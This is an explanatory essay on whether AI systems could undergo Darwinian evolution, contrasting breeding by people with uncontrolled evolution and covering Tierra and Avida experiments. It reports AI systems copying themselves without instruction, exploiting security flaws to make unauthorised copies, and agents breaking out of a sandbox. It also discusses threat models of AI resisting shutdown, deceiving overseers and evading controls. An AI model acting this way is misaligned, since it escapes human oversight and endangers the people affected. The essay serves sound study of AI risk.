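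### What makes an AI evolvable

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels also warned about evolving AI, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Szathmáry is a theorist of how life became complex, Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. The Parmenides Foundation's *Speeches by Eörs Szathmáry at the World Science Forum in Budapest* lists a talk he gave in November 2024 on evolvable AI as an existential threat. The three are more cautious than Hendrycks about the present. Their critic Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they don't claim AIs already undergo Darwinian evolution, but argue that the field is moving dangerously close to it.

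In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". This definition is broad because what gets copied need not be a whole AI and may be just a prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model. If users copy a prompt that works well, alter it and pass on the better versions, the prompt evolves while the model stays the same. A learning rule, the procedure by which a model adjusts itself, can evolve in the same way.

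Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" and list five conditions to look for. The system must be able to start new copies, and its prompts, memories or code must persist in them. Something must rewrite that inherited material, and rewards, markets or deletion must select among the results. The system also needs access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers. An agent that keeps notes, edits its own instructions and can rent a server meets many more of these conditions than a chatbot that forgets every conversation and cannot launch another copy of itself, which meets almost none.

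### From breeding to an open ecosystem

Müller and colleagues think that several trends lead from the breeder scenario, in which people choose which AIs to copy, towards the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. The most technical trend is that the breeder's work is being automated, as The Brighter Side of News describes in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, rediscovering core ideas of machine learning. Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine write new code, test it and build on what works. In RepliBench experiments, an AI may deploy itself, acquire resources and write code that propagates.

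A breeder makes variants, judges them and copies the best. Software has been shown to do each of these jobs. The forecast is that someone will combine them in a system that runs without supervision. The Brighter Side of News reports that existing projects largely remain in sandboxes, or sealed test environments, with people overseeing them. Müller and colleagues, in their July 2026 reply to Boudry, point to AI systems that have copied themselves without being explicitly told to, but grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

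Selection is also spreading beyond the original developers. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download, alter and redistribute it. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, say that with so many people shaping fitness, the situation "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Selection also acts more than once on the same system. A company may select for docility, then a platform for whatever holds users' attention, and criminals for skill at attack. Traits that the company bred out can therefore return later. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, but these successive rounds weaken any assurance that rests on the developer's intentions alone.

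Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI could fail even if only careful people did it. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which means "closing the very gap that enables human control". Unlike the claim about farming, which rests on thousands of years of experience, the claim about AI is a prediction. It assumes that a more capable system will also be inclined to use that capability to resist control.

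Müller and colleagues point out another problem, which exists whatever the AI's inclinations. Breeders judge AIs by their behaviour, and behavioural tests are poor at catching rare catastrophic failures. If a model goes badly wrong once in a million decisions, a test of 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If the developer then runs a million copies that each make 100 decisions a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day. The same problem applies to any widely copied system that people understand only by observing its behaviour.

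Leitl argued in 2000 that once AIs were evolving in the open, attempts to stop them would select for stealth. Müller and colleagues make the same argument by analogy with antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. They hold that control of evolving AI will select for ways around it unless the control is "100% efficient". The evidence from bacteria is overwhelming, but it applies only to populations that are already multiplying and varying. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) adds a concern about AIs still in a sandbox. If evolution there can produce deceptive systems, one of them might seem safe until somebody releases it.

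### Evolution with ready-made parts

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because evolution depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, and he imagines millions or even billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. But training a large model takes weeks or months, so lineages that changed only through complete retraining would pass through few generations in a decade. Müller and colleagues argue more convincingly that AI could evolve quickly because AIs can inherit working parts that something else has already produced.

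Developers can attach an adapter, a small set of additional numbers, to a model to change its behaviour or give it a skill. They can also merge models by combining their internal numbers into a new model. This is compared to the way one lineage of bacteria can acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from another. The Brighter Side of News also reports a comparison with cancer, since a tumour can grow by reactivating developmental programs that its host's genome already contains.

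Suppose an ability needs ten changes to a program, none of which helps until all ten are in place, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising when the program is copied. The chance that all ten arise in the same copy is one in 10³⁰. A program that incorporates a finished module gets all ten at once. Swapping modules that already work also avoids much of the brittleness that Farmer and Belin saw in computer viruses, and public libraries of human-written code contain an enormous number of such modules.

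Evolving AI would have two further advantages over organisms. It could pass on what it had learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit their parent's muscles. For example, an agent could save an improved method, and every later copy would start with it. Evolving AI could also improve by design, because a language model can examine why a variant failed and write a likely fix. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

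Developers use these techniques routinely, but the comparison with bacteria tends to hide their limits. An adapter generally fits only the model it was made for, and merging works best between closely related models, so useful parts would spread more easily within a family of models than between families. For now, people also test the combinations and discard the failures. Without people doing this, the speed of evolution would depend on how often untested combinations work, and that rate can't be inferred from bacteria.

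### A new major transition

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith popularized the idea of major transitions in a 1995 book. These are rare events that change how evolution works, either by joining separate things into a new kind of individual or by changing how organisms store and pass on information. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

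The origin of many-celled life is the clearest example. Single cells reproduce for themselves, and selection favours those that leave the most descendants. When cells formed groups that reproduced as wholes, selection began to act mainly on the groups, which became bodies. *The selfish ribosome* explains that selection among the cells inside a body never fully stops, but that the body keeps it under tight control, partly through checkpoints that a cell must pass before it divides. Cancer develops when a cell gets past these checkpoints and multiplies outside the body's control. Bodies could also evolve organs that no single cell could, such as eyes and brains. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, stress that a transition changes what can evolve.

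Müller and colleagues see early signs of both kinds of change in AI. Adapters and recipes for merging models are a new form of heredity, and teams of AI agents have begun to work as units. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* treats these changes separately, and the evidence for the first is stronger. A merged model does inherit from its parents in a way that no animal can. A team of agents resembles a body only if teams multiply as wholes and their members largely stop multiplying separately. An operator who duplicates a successful team comes close to meeting the first requirement, but the second is not met, because other people still copy the same models to use outside the team.

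By the paper's own account, two further conditions are missing. People still maintain the machines that AI runs on, as they did in Butler's day, and deployment rules prevent open-ended evolution. The abstract therefore says only that evolvable AI "could" change what evolution acts on and what evolving things are made of, and calls the result a possible "Life 2.0".

Szathmáry goes further in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research release, warning of a transition in which evolvable AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". The theory of major transitions does not imply this, nor does it settle whether people would instead merge with AI or live alongside it. Bacteria, for example, are still everywhere, billions of years after more complex cells appeared. Starting from the same theory, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed a transition in which humans and AI become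 one evolutionary individual, as two microbes once fused into the ancestor of all complex cells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls their idea speculative.

### Danger without human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. Müller and colleagues call this "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think a more important threshold may be the point at which AI is complex enough to evolve towards greater complexity, which is close to the threshold that von Neumann proposed for self-building machines. An AI could cross this threshold while still much less intelligent than a person.

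Proponents' best evidence that simple replicators can evolve to exploit others comes from Tierra, a world of digital organisms that the ecologist Tom Ray created. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that shorter and faster programs evolved there, then parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Other artificial worlds have shown similar patterns. This supports the paper's claim that selfish replication reliably produces cheating and parasitism "even in very simple systems". But the victims were other small programs in the same memory, so Tierra does not show that software would evolve ways to exploit people.

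Müller and colleagues support that step with analogies, mainly to rabies. The virus has five genes and no nervous system. It infects an animal's brain, collects in its saliva, and often makes the animal aggressive, so that it bites others and passes the virus on. Something with no intelligence can therefore manipulate a mammal. People also have weak points, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for affection, which according to the paper current language models can already exploit.

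A parasite may benefit from a change in its host's behavior without having evolved a way to cause it. Wasps that carry the parasite *Xenos vesparum* may desert their nests, which may help the parasite, but *Zombies without puppeteers* argues that an infected wasp might leave simply because it is unwell. Similarly, a chatbot's flattery may keep people talking and help the chatbot spread even if it is only a by-product of training on human conversation. The flattery could harm people either way, even if the chatbot is not intelligent. But such harm need not endanger humanity as a whole. Rabies kills tens of thousands of people a year and has never posed a threat on that scale.

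The case for a larger threat rests on shared resources. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival, even without special circumstances. An AI population that used a thousandth of the world's electricity and doubled its use every year would need all of it within ten years, and this could happen without any hostility to humans. But "sooner or later" assumes that nothing else halts the growth first. Rabbits could in principle cover the Earth by the same calculation, but disease, predators and hunger prevent it.

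Müller and colleagues do have an example in which nothing halted the growth in time. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life at the time, and as it built up in the air, it made much of the planet uninhabitable for those organisms. This is a strong natural example of mass harm by something without goals. However, cyanobacteria lived on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, which were all around them, while evolving AI would need chips and power stations that people still build and run.

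## The case that human selection keeps AI obedient

An AI system, unlike cyanobacteria, multiplies when a company releases it or a customer pays for it. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this difference largely determines what kind of AI will evolve. Goertzel had made a similar point to the Extropians when he said that an AI's fitness would be its usefulness to its masters, but Boudry and Friederich add a theory of which kinds of selection produce selfish creatures. They set aside the argument from instrumental goals, which does not depend on evolution.

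### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they object that very different processes can meet these minimal conditions. They describe the differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces". A Darwinian space is an imaginary map of evolving populations, and each of its dimensions is a property that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. One dimension is how accurately copying preserves the original. Another is how smoothly fitness changes with design, because selection can improve something step by step only if small changes usually have small effects. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics rather than luck.

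Evolution is most fully Darwinian in one corner of this map, and most wild animals are close to that corner. Empires are further away, since some grow faster than others but none clearly reproduces. AI is also some way from the corner. Digital copying can be almost free of errors, and Hendrycks does not say whether AI's variations would be accidents or deliberate redesigns. Developers also borrow freely from one another, which mixes AI lineages together, and Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection has less effect when traits cross between lineages so easily. This last point is weak by itself because bacteria, as they acknowledge, swap genes all the time and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

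The case relies mostly on foresight. Foresight can guide which variations are tried, as when aircraft engineers use physics to avoid testing wings at random. It can also guide which variations are kept, and this matters more. Suppose random changes make one AI in a hundred slow to shut down when told to. On an unattended network, that AI would keep running while others stopped, and the trait would become more common. In a company's test laboratory, the company would delete that AI, so the trait would disappear even though variation and heredity are the same in both cases.

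Lewontin's conditions cover both natural and artificial selection, and Hendrycks noted in an appendix that the difference between them has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept the broad definition but accuse him of changing its meaning partway through his argument. He shows that AI undergoes selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then predicts selfishness from what selection does in the wild, where nobody is choosing. This criticism succeeds because evidence about wild animals cannot show what a breeder will produce.

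### What the breeder controls

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most of them choose their own mates. People made many dog breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in the same position as these dogs. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild with slightly altered copies of itself. People also have good reasons to reject a system that is deceitful or power-seeking.

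The comparison is also a reply to Hendrycks's very broad definition of selfishness, under which anything that spreads its own information at people's expense is selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that it would be similarly misleading to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by growing floppy ears, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears.

A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Such systems would be domesticated in the technical sense, because people would still decide which ones to copy. Human selection could therefore protect only against AI that has aims of its own, not against people who use obedient AI for bad ends.

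The argument also stops applying if AI starts to copy itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing for computing time and money over many generations would probably become like animals, seeking dominance and resisting being switched off. They call this a grave danger. Domesticated species do escape, and the biological review *Getting Back to Nature* stresses that domestication "is not always a one-way process". It also notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly equipped for the wild, so an escaped AI might start at a disadvantage too.

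Boudry and Friederich think that a highly intelligent AI that escaped human control could plan its own successors instead of evolving blindly, perhaps with more foresight than people have ever applied to theirs. They therefore expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show why foresight would not be enough to make such evolution safe. In their mathematical model, each member of a lineage chooses between two actions, and only one of the actions pays off in any generation. The lineage grows fastest when the share of members choosing the first action equals *p*, the probability that it pays off. If the share is *f* instead, the loss of growth (measured in logarithms) is:

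R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose the first action pays off 80% of the time, but the agents judge new variants of themselves by a test that wrongly treats 60% as ideal. If they generate more variants, they reach 60% sooner, and their test scores keep improving. But the loss settles at about 0.09, so the lineage multiplies by about 9% less per generation than it could. Natural selection can eventually correct the error in this model, though perhaps slowly, because the behaviour that spreads fastest is also the right behaviour. People couldn't count on that with AI, because what spreads best may not be what they want. Likewise, human breeders can fully control reproduction and still breed the wrong thing if their test is wrong.

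### Competition between companies

Hendrycks worried mainly that competition would force companies to choose ruthless AI regardless of their preferences. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers want safe flights. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite predictions that commercial pressure would weaken its safety standards.

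Boudry and Friederich grant that AI differs from both nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as the loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI may be harder to make safe, but that neither difference gives selfish AI an advantage.

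Competition can favour safety, but only where the people choosing an AI also suffer from the harm it does or are held liable for it. In the airline example, passengers punish careless airlines because they suffer in a crash themselves. AI markets often lack this feature. The owner of an AI agent that quietly breaks the law may profit while others are harmed, and then customers have no reason to choose a more scrupulous agent. Liability law could give them one.

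### Selected for usefulness

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion by asking where wants come from. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that living things must constantly rebuild themselves from food and energy or die, so natural selection gave them internal signals that serve as proxies for survival. Bitterness, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Creatures that compete for scarce resources also evolved drives to acquire them and to dominate rivals.

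AI has no such history. If the power fails, a language model stops, and data centre staff restart it. Its goals come from users, and people keep the systems that serve them well. Heylighen concludes that this selection makes AI submissive, or sycophantic, so it flatters users and agrees with them. He worries about those users, since chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some of them.

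He also rejects the idea that an AI would seize power as a step towards some other goal. He argues that this idea assumes a machine that compares every possible course of action by a single measure of value, which no machine could do. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible courses, and the real world has far more. Language models avoid the problem by continuing a text in ways that human writing makes plausible, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

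This part of Heylighen's argument is weak. People cannot examine every course of action either, yet they notice that money and influence help with most plans, and an AI that has learned from human writing could pick up the same shortcut. His argument about drives is stronger. He traces the urge to dominate to natural selection, so his reassurance, like Boudry and Friederich's, holds only while usefulness decides which AI survives.

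### Many breeders, or an ecology

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised *The Selfish Machine* in their paper on evolvable AI, and Boudry answered them in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a shorter version in July 2026, together with a reply by Müller and colleagues.

Müller and colleagues think that when anyone can download and alter a model, selection resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry answers that husbandry was always like this, since thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central programme, and often without meaning to. He adds that a diversity of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as dogs became both lapdogs and guard dogs.

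His answer to the problem of malicious users is similar. If a platform selects AI for holding people's attention, or criminals select it for skill at attack, they are breeding it for traits they want. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that explains the harm without any need to think of cigarettes as selfish.

Boudry is right that selection does not become blind just because many breeders do it. But diversity helps only if the breeders want different things. If most of them want AI that is cheap and hard to stop using, their separate choices favor the same traits. A criminal who selects programs for their ability to spread without help is a special case, because success would end the criminal's control over the programs' reproduction. Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like without planning a breed, between deliberate breeding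 and natural selection. Much of the selection of downloadable models is probably unconscious in this sense.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues see an important difference between AI and cows bred for milk. Selecting AI for cognitive capacity "may erode control and weaken the alignment", according to a figure caption reproduced by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Alignment is the match between an AI's behaviour and what people intend.

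Boudry replies by pointing to chess computers, which programmers have been selecting for better play for decades. They now play far better than the best grandmasters but have not become harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance does not come with intelligence, and that either somebody must program it or thousands of generations of blind selection must produce it.

The chess example refutes the claim that any increase in ability brings a desire for power, but it is a poor guide to general-purpose AI. A chess program has no information about its operator or off switch, so it could not resist control however well it played. *The Selfish Machine* itself describes a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted. It also reports that many people expect companies to have strong incentives to build AI with "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and how people train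 it. Müller and colleagues do not need to assume that AI desires power. In their reply, they describe a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, and a system can become harder to control only because its owners no longer follow what it is doing.

Selection for one trait may also change another by accident. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of 20 AI agents that differed only in their written instructions. The agents multiplied five-digit numbers for pay. When one went bankrupt, a new agent with an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it. One market fined agents for wrong answers. The other did not fine mistakes but charged agents for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The agents had no information about these rules and received no feedback.

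| Market | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market rewarded brevity, and this made answers less accurate even though nobody had selected for wrong ones, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy tended to rise without selection, so random rewriting of the instructions does not explain the collapse in accuracy.

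This supports Müller and colleagues' concern that breeders can change traits they are not watching. It is not evidence that intelligence and resistance to control are linked in the same way, because Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link researchers already knew about. Any customer who checked the sums would have noticed the problem and could have started selecting against it. Breeding would fail more seriously if the unwanted trait were hard to see.

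### Evolved deception and copied deception

Deceptiveness is such a trait, and Müller and colleagues argued that language models already show it. Boudry thinks the deception is mostly imitation. Language models learn from text by people who lie and scheme, so a model given a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it declares love when given a romance. For deception to have evolved, deceptive AI would have to leave more copies than honest AI over many generations. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive.

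*The Selfish Machine* considers an AI that understands what its breeders want and hides its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would do this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up gradually without the designers noticing and selecting against it. How likely this is depends on how often tests catch a deceptive AI and how much an undetected one gains, which researchers can explore with mathematical models.

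Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people, especially when the AI can also act on its own. An AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inheritable variations, so deception could lead to uncontrolled evolution even if evolution had not produced the deception.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that an AI has no interests of its own for the leverage to serve. A moth whose wings mimic something else deceives predators without knowing it, and its genes spread as a result. A language model gains nothing comparable, he argues, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks the word "goal" misleads people because an evolved animal's goals are lasting drives tied to its own survival, whereas an AI's goal is a narrow target for the task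 at hand. He says a language model will sit idle forever unless it receives a request.

This describes a chatbot fairly, but it fits less well for AI agents that work for long periods on a single instruction. A commenter on Boudry's essay cites an incident in July 2026, when agents running OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that people had set, so the incident is not evidence of an evolved drive to survive. It shows that an AI can overstep its limits while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Boudry argues more convincingly on whether deception has evolved, but Müller and colleagues make the stronger case that it could be dangerous even if it hasn't.

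### Judging AI by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues also still argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by what it does, and that such tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk". But he says all breeding worked this way until recently, and that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI's growing opacity to a return to this older kind of engineering, which also had accidents. Potato breeders, for example, sometimes produced poisonous plants when a dormant gene became active again.

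The history of breeding, which Boudry cites as a precedent, shows that people can get what they want without understanding how it works. But it doesn't resolve the problem of rare catastrophes that Müller and colleagues raise. A poisonous potato variety harms those who eat it, and growers can then abandon it, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model is present in every copy from the first day. An AI with situational awareness might also behave differently when people are watching, which a potato can't do.

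### How near the ecosystem scenario is

After this exchange, both sides agree that natural selection can work on software as it does on living things, and that breeding differs fundamentally from blind selection. Neither claims that AI systems are already evolving in the wild, but both think such evolution would be dangerous and hard to stop once it began. Boudry also endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

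Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close this danger is. His letter, as they quote it, calls their assessment "overstated". Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose AI agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that the agents earn the chance to reproduce by doing well on two sets of coding problems that people chose. The process therefore still counts as breeding by the criterion both sides accept.

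The reply's better evidence comes from two experiments on copying. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being told to. In the other, they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues argue that these abilities provide a route to the ecosystem scenario and are improving at an alarming rate. Boudry's later essay does not discuss the experiments. He argues from the fact that people have controlled AI's reproduction so far, which is weaker evidence about the future if an AI can copy itself onto other people's machines. But the experiments show only that AI can make copies. For evolution to occur, the copies would also have to survive, vary and reproduce for many generations before anyone removed them.

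In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has only ever been domesticated. They replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, since many experts had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to foresee which feral AI might cause trouble, but that difficulty gives little reason for confidence that none is near.

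They also differ on how bad an escape would be. Boudry thinks it plausible that self-replicating AI will eventually escape, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting down the AI that has escaped, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Müller and colleagues think governments should plan for the worst outcome when the possibilities include the collapse of society. Boudry rejects this appeal to the precautionary principle.

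## What digital organisms have evolved, and where they stopped

Researchers have been evolving self-copying programs for decades, with modest results. The programs adapt fast, often in ways their makers did not foresee, and then change little. Boudry and his critics both expect the evolution of AI outside human control to be powerful once it begins. But if evolving programs always level off well short of intelligence, the first of Finney's five assumptions fails, because such evolution would not produce an AI at all.

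### How Tierra works

Random changes break most ordinary programs, as Farmer and Belin had noted of computer viruses. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, blamed this partly on the number of possible instructions. An instruction in ordinary machine code often contains a number, such as a memory address, and each different number makes a different instruction. By that count, some versions of the Core War language have about 10¹¹ instructions, whereas DNA has 64 three-letter "words". Tierra, the virtual computer that Ray designed for evolving programs, has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. They use every five-bit pattern, so flipping any bit in an instruction produces another valid one.

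Tierra also has no numerical addresses. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve as marks, written here as 0 and 1. When a program executes a jump followed by the marks 0001, the processor searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. Ray took this idea from molecules, which bind when their shapes fit together. Such a jump can still work after a mutation has shifted the code around it.

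The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, which runs for a short time before the next program gets a turn. A program can read and execute code anywhere in memory, but it can write only in its own block and in one that it reserves for its offspring. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting the program at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program moves forward when one of its instructions causes an error, so the reaper deletes defective programs early and most others eventually.

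Tierra introduces mutations by flipping about one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Mutations also arise when instructions occasionally misfire, for example by adding two instead of one.

### Parasites, hyperparasites and cheats

Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. It found the marks at its two ends, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, reserved a block of memory of that length and called a routine that copied the instructions one at a time. Its descendants filled the memory after about 400,000 executed instructions.

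A single flipped bit can then create a parasite. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marks 1100, and the whole program ends with 1110. If a mutation turns the 1100 into 1110, the mutant calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring has no copying routine but still calls one. If a neighbour within a few hundred instructions has the right marks, the offspring's processor runs that neighbour's routine and makes another parasite. This doesn't directly harm the host, but the parasite reproduces faster because it has less code to copy. When parasites become too common, many have no host within reach. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper deletes them and the hosts recover.

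Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyperparasites also appeared, including one of 80 instructions that differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite's code keeps control and loads the hyperparasite's address and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor copies the hyperparasite.

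This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved in this population. They could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each needed a neighbour to pass the processor to the right place. Finally, cheats, which were programs of 27 instructions, settled between these neighbours and captured the processor as it passed.

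Ray designed none of these relationships, so they are good evidence that selection can find strategies nobody had in mind. But each strategy was a way of getting copied with less code, or with another program's code or processor time. Many programs became simpler as the community grew more complicated. The smallest, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

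### How Tierra levelled off

The trend towards short programs was partly due to the settings. Short programs have an advantage if every program gets the same amount of processor time, but Ray could give longer ones more. When the settings favoured long programs, they usually grew to the upper hundreds of instructions and stopped, though in one run they passed 23,000.

His longest runs favoured neither short nor long programs and lasted for up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Programs stayed about 80 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, calm periods alternated with chaotic ones, but no lasting community of much longer programs evolved.

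Mutation may have been part of the reason, because the error rate per instruction stayed the same as programs grew. Copying errors occur in between one in 31 and one in 12 births for an 80-instruction program, while a 1,000-instruction program averages between 0.4 and one error per birth. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant program length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately.

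Longer programs are not necessarily more complex, either. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish measured the information content of Tierran programs and found no growth in complexity. Ray conceded in *Network Tierra* (1997) that the original experiment had produced "only modest increases in complexity".

Ray's remedy was a larger and more varied world. In a 1994 article from the California Academy of Sciences, he called the global computer network "the ideal habitat" for complex digital organisms because of its size and changing conditions. Volunteers would lend their computers' spare processing time, and programs would move between machines to use it. Selection might then favour programs that could sense conditions on other machines and move accordingly. *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves* states the hope of setting off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion,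 the burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago.

The networked version started with a more elaborate ancestor. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, described a program whose ten threads, or parts that run at the same time, worked like the cells of a body. Two handled reproduction and eight gathered data. *Evolution of Complexity* explains that Ray wanted threads to specialise because animals owe their complexity to having many types of cell that do different jobs. Some threads did specialise, and new "tissues" evolved, in some cases because a gene duplicated and its copies took on different functions, as often happens in nature. However, there was no rapid diversification like that of animals in the Cambrian explosion.

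### Avida and the value of stepping stones

In Avida, another world of digital organisms, programs can do more than copy themselves. They get extra processor time if they read in numbers and output the correct answer to a logical problem. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how evolution builds an ability that needs many parts working together.

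The hardest of their nine problems, EQU (for "equals"), requires a program to compare two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the four-bit strings 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs logic, and a program must use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to solve EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

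Each population had 3,600 organisms, all starting as copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not solve any of the problems. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of them blanks that mutations could turn into working instructions. Solving either of the two easiest problems doubled an organism's processing speed, solving harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and solving EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism that solved all nine would run about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as an equally long one that solved none.

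The researchers then varied which problems earned a reward:

| Problems that earned extra processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Populations rewarded only for EQU tested more variants on average than populations rewarded for the simpler abilities as well, about 21 million against 12 million, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But they failed to evolve EQU because selection did not preserve the simpler abilities it could build on. No particular ability was essential, since at least one population in ten still evolved EQU whichever one or two simpler abilities the researchers left unrewarded.

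Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. The ability to perform EQU appeared at the 111th change from the ancestor, in an organism with 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the ability. Most of the 35 had evolved earlier, and the organism also used 22 of them to solve simpler problems.

The 110th change on the route to EQU destroyed the organism's ability to solve one of the easiest problems and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms carried that exact code, yet one of them produced the offspring that solved EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful change in that offspring, it could no longer solve EQU. So evolving a better ability can depend on harmful changes and on organisms that survive them.

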